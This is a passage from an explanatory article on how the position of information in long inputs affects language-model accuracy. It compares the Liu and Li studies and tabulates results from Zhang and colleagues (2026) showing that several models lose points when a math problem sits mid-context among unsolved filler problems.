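The drop from 22 points to 2 is not a clean measure of progress, because the two studies used different questions and distractors. Liu and colleagues' distractors were relevant to the question, while Li and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same dataset, so most were probably unrelated to it. Newer models have also probably memorized more facts, and a model that already knows the answer gets it right wherever the passage is.

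Liu and colleagues' inputs of twenty passages, about 3,000 tokens, are short by current standards. A test with inputs this short can't detect a weakness that appears only in longer ones, such as the lower accuracy *NovelQA* found after the first 100,000 tokens.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, found such weaknesses in models released in 2026. They placed a school-level math problem in the middle or at the end of a long input, filled the rest with other text, and tested 50 problems in each condition. The kinds of filler included other math problems with worked solutions and math problems without solutions.

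| Model | 64,000 tokens, solved problems: end | 64,000 tokens, solved problems: middle | 8,000 tokens, unsolved problems: end | 8,000 tokens, unsolved problems: middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96% | 8% | 98% | 22% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (newer) | 100% | 68% | 100% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (newer) | 100% | 96% | 100% | 68% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98% | 92% | 94% | 40% |
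| Kimi-K2.6 (newer) | 94% | 96% | 98% | 78% |

With solved problems as filler, the newer DeepSeek and Kimi models did about as well in the middle as at the end. With unsolved problems, every model in the table lost at least 14 points, even at 8,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 100% to 68%, although DeepSeek-V4 had a gap of only 2.7 points in Li and colleagues' English test. The three newer models in the table lost points even though they all used their reasoning modes.

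Zhang and colleagues moved the problem itself, not a passage that answers a question. A model can therefore fail by solving the wrong problem, which isn't possible when the question stands alone at the end of the prompt. The five older models they tested seem to have done this often. When the problem was in the middle, 76% of their wrong answers matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end. When Zhang and colleagues put a second copy of the problem at the end of the 8,000-token input, all nine models in the study scored within 4 points of what they scored with the problem only at the end.

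The third kind of filler, unrelated text from Wikipedia and the news, is closer to the distractors in Li and colleagues' test. At 8,000 tokens, none of the five older models lost more than 4 points in the middle. At 64,000 tokens, three still lost almost nothing, but Qwen 2.5-7B lost 30 points.
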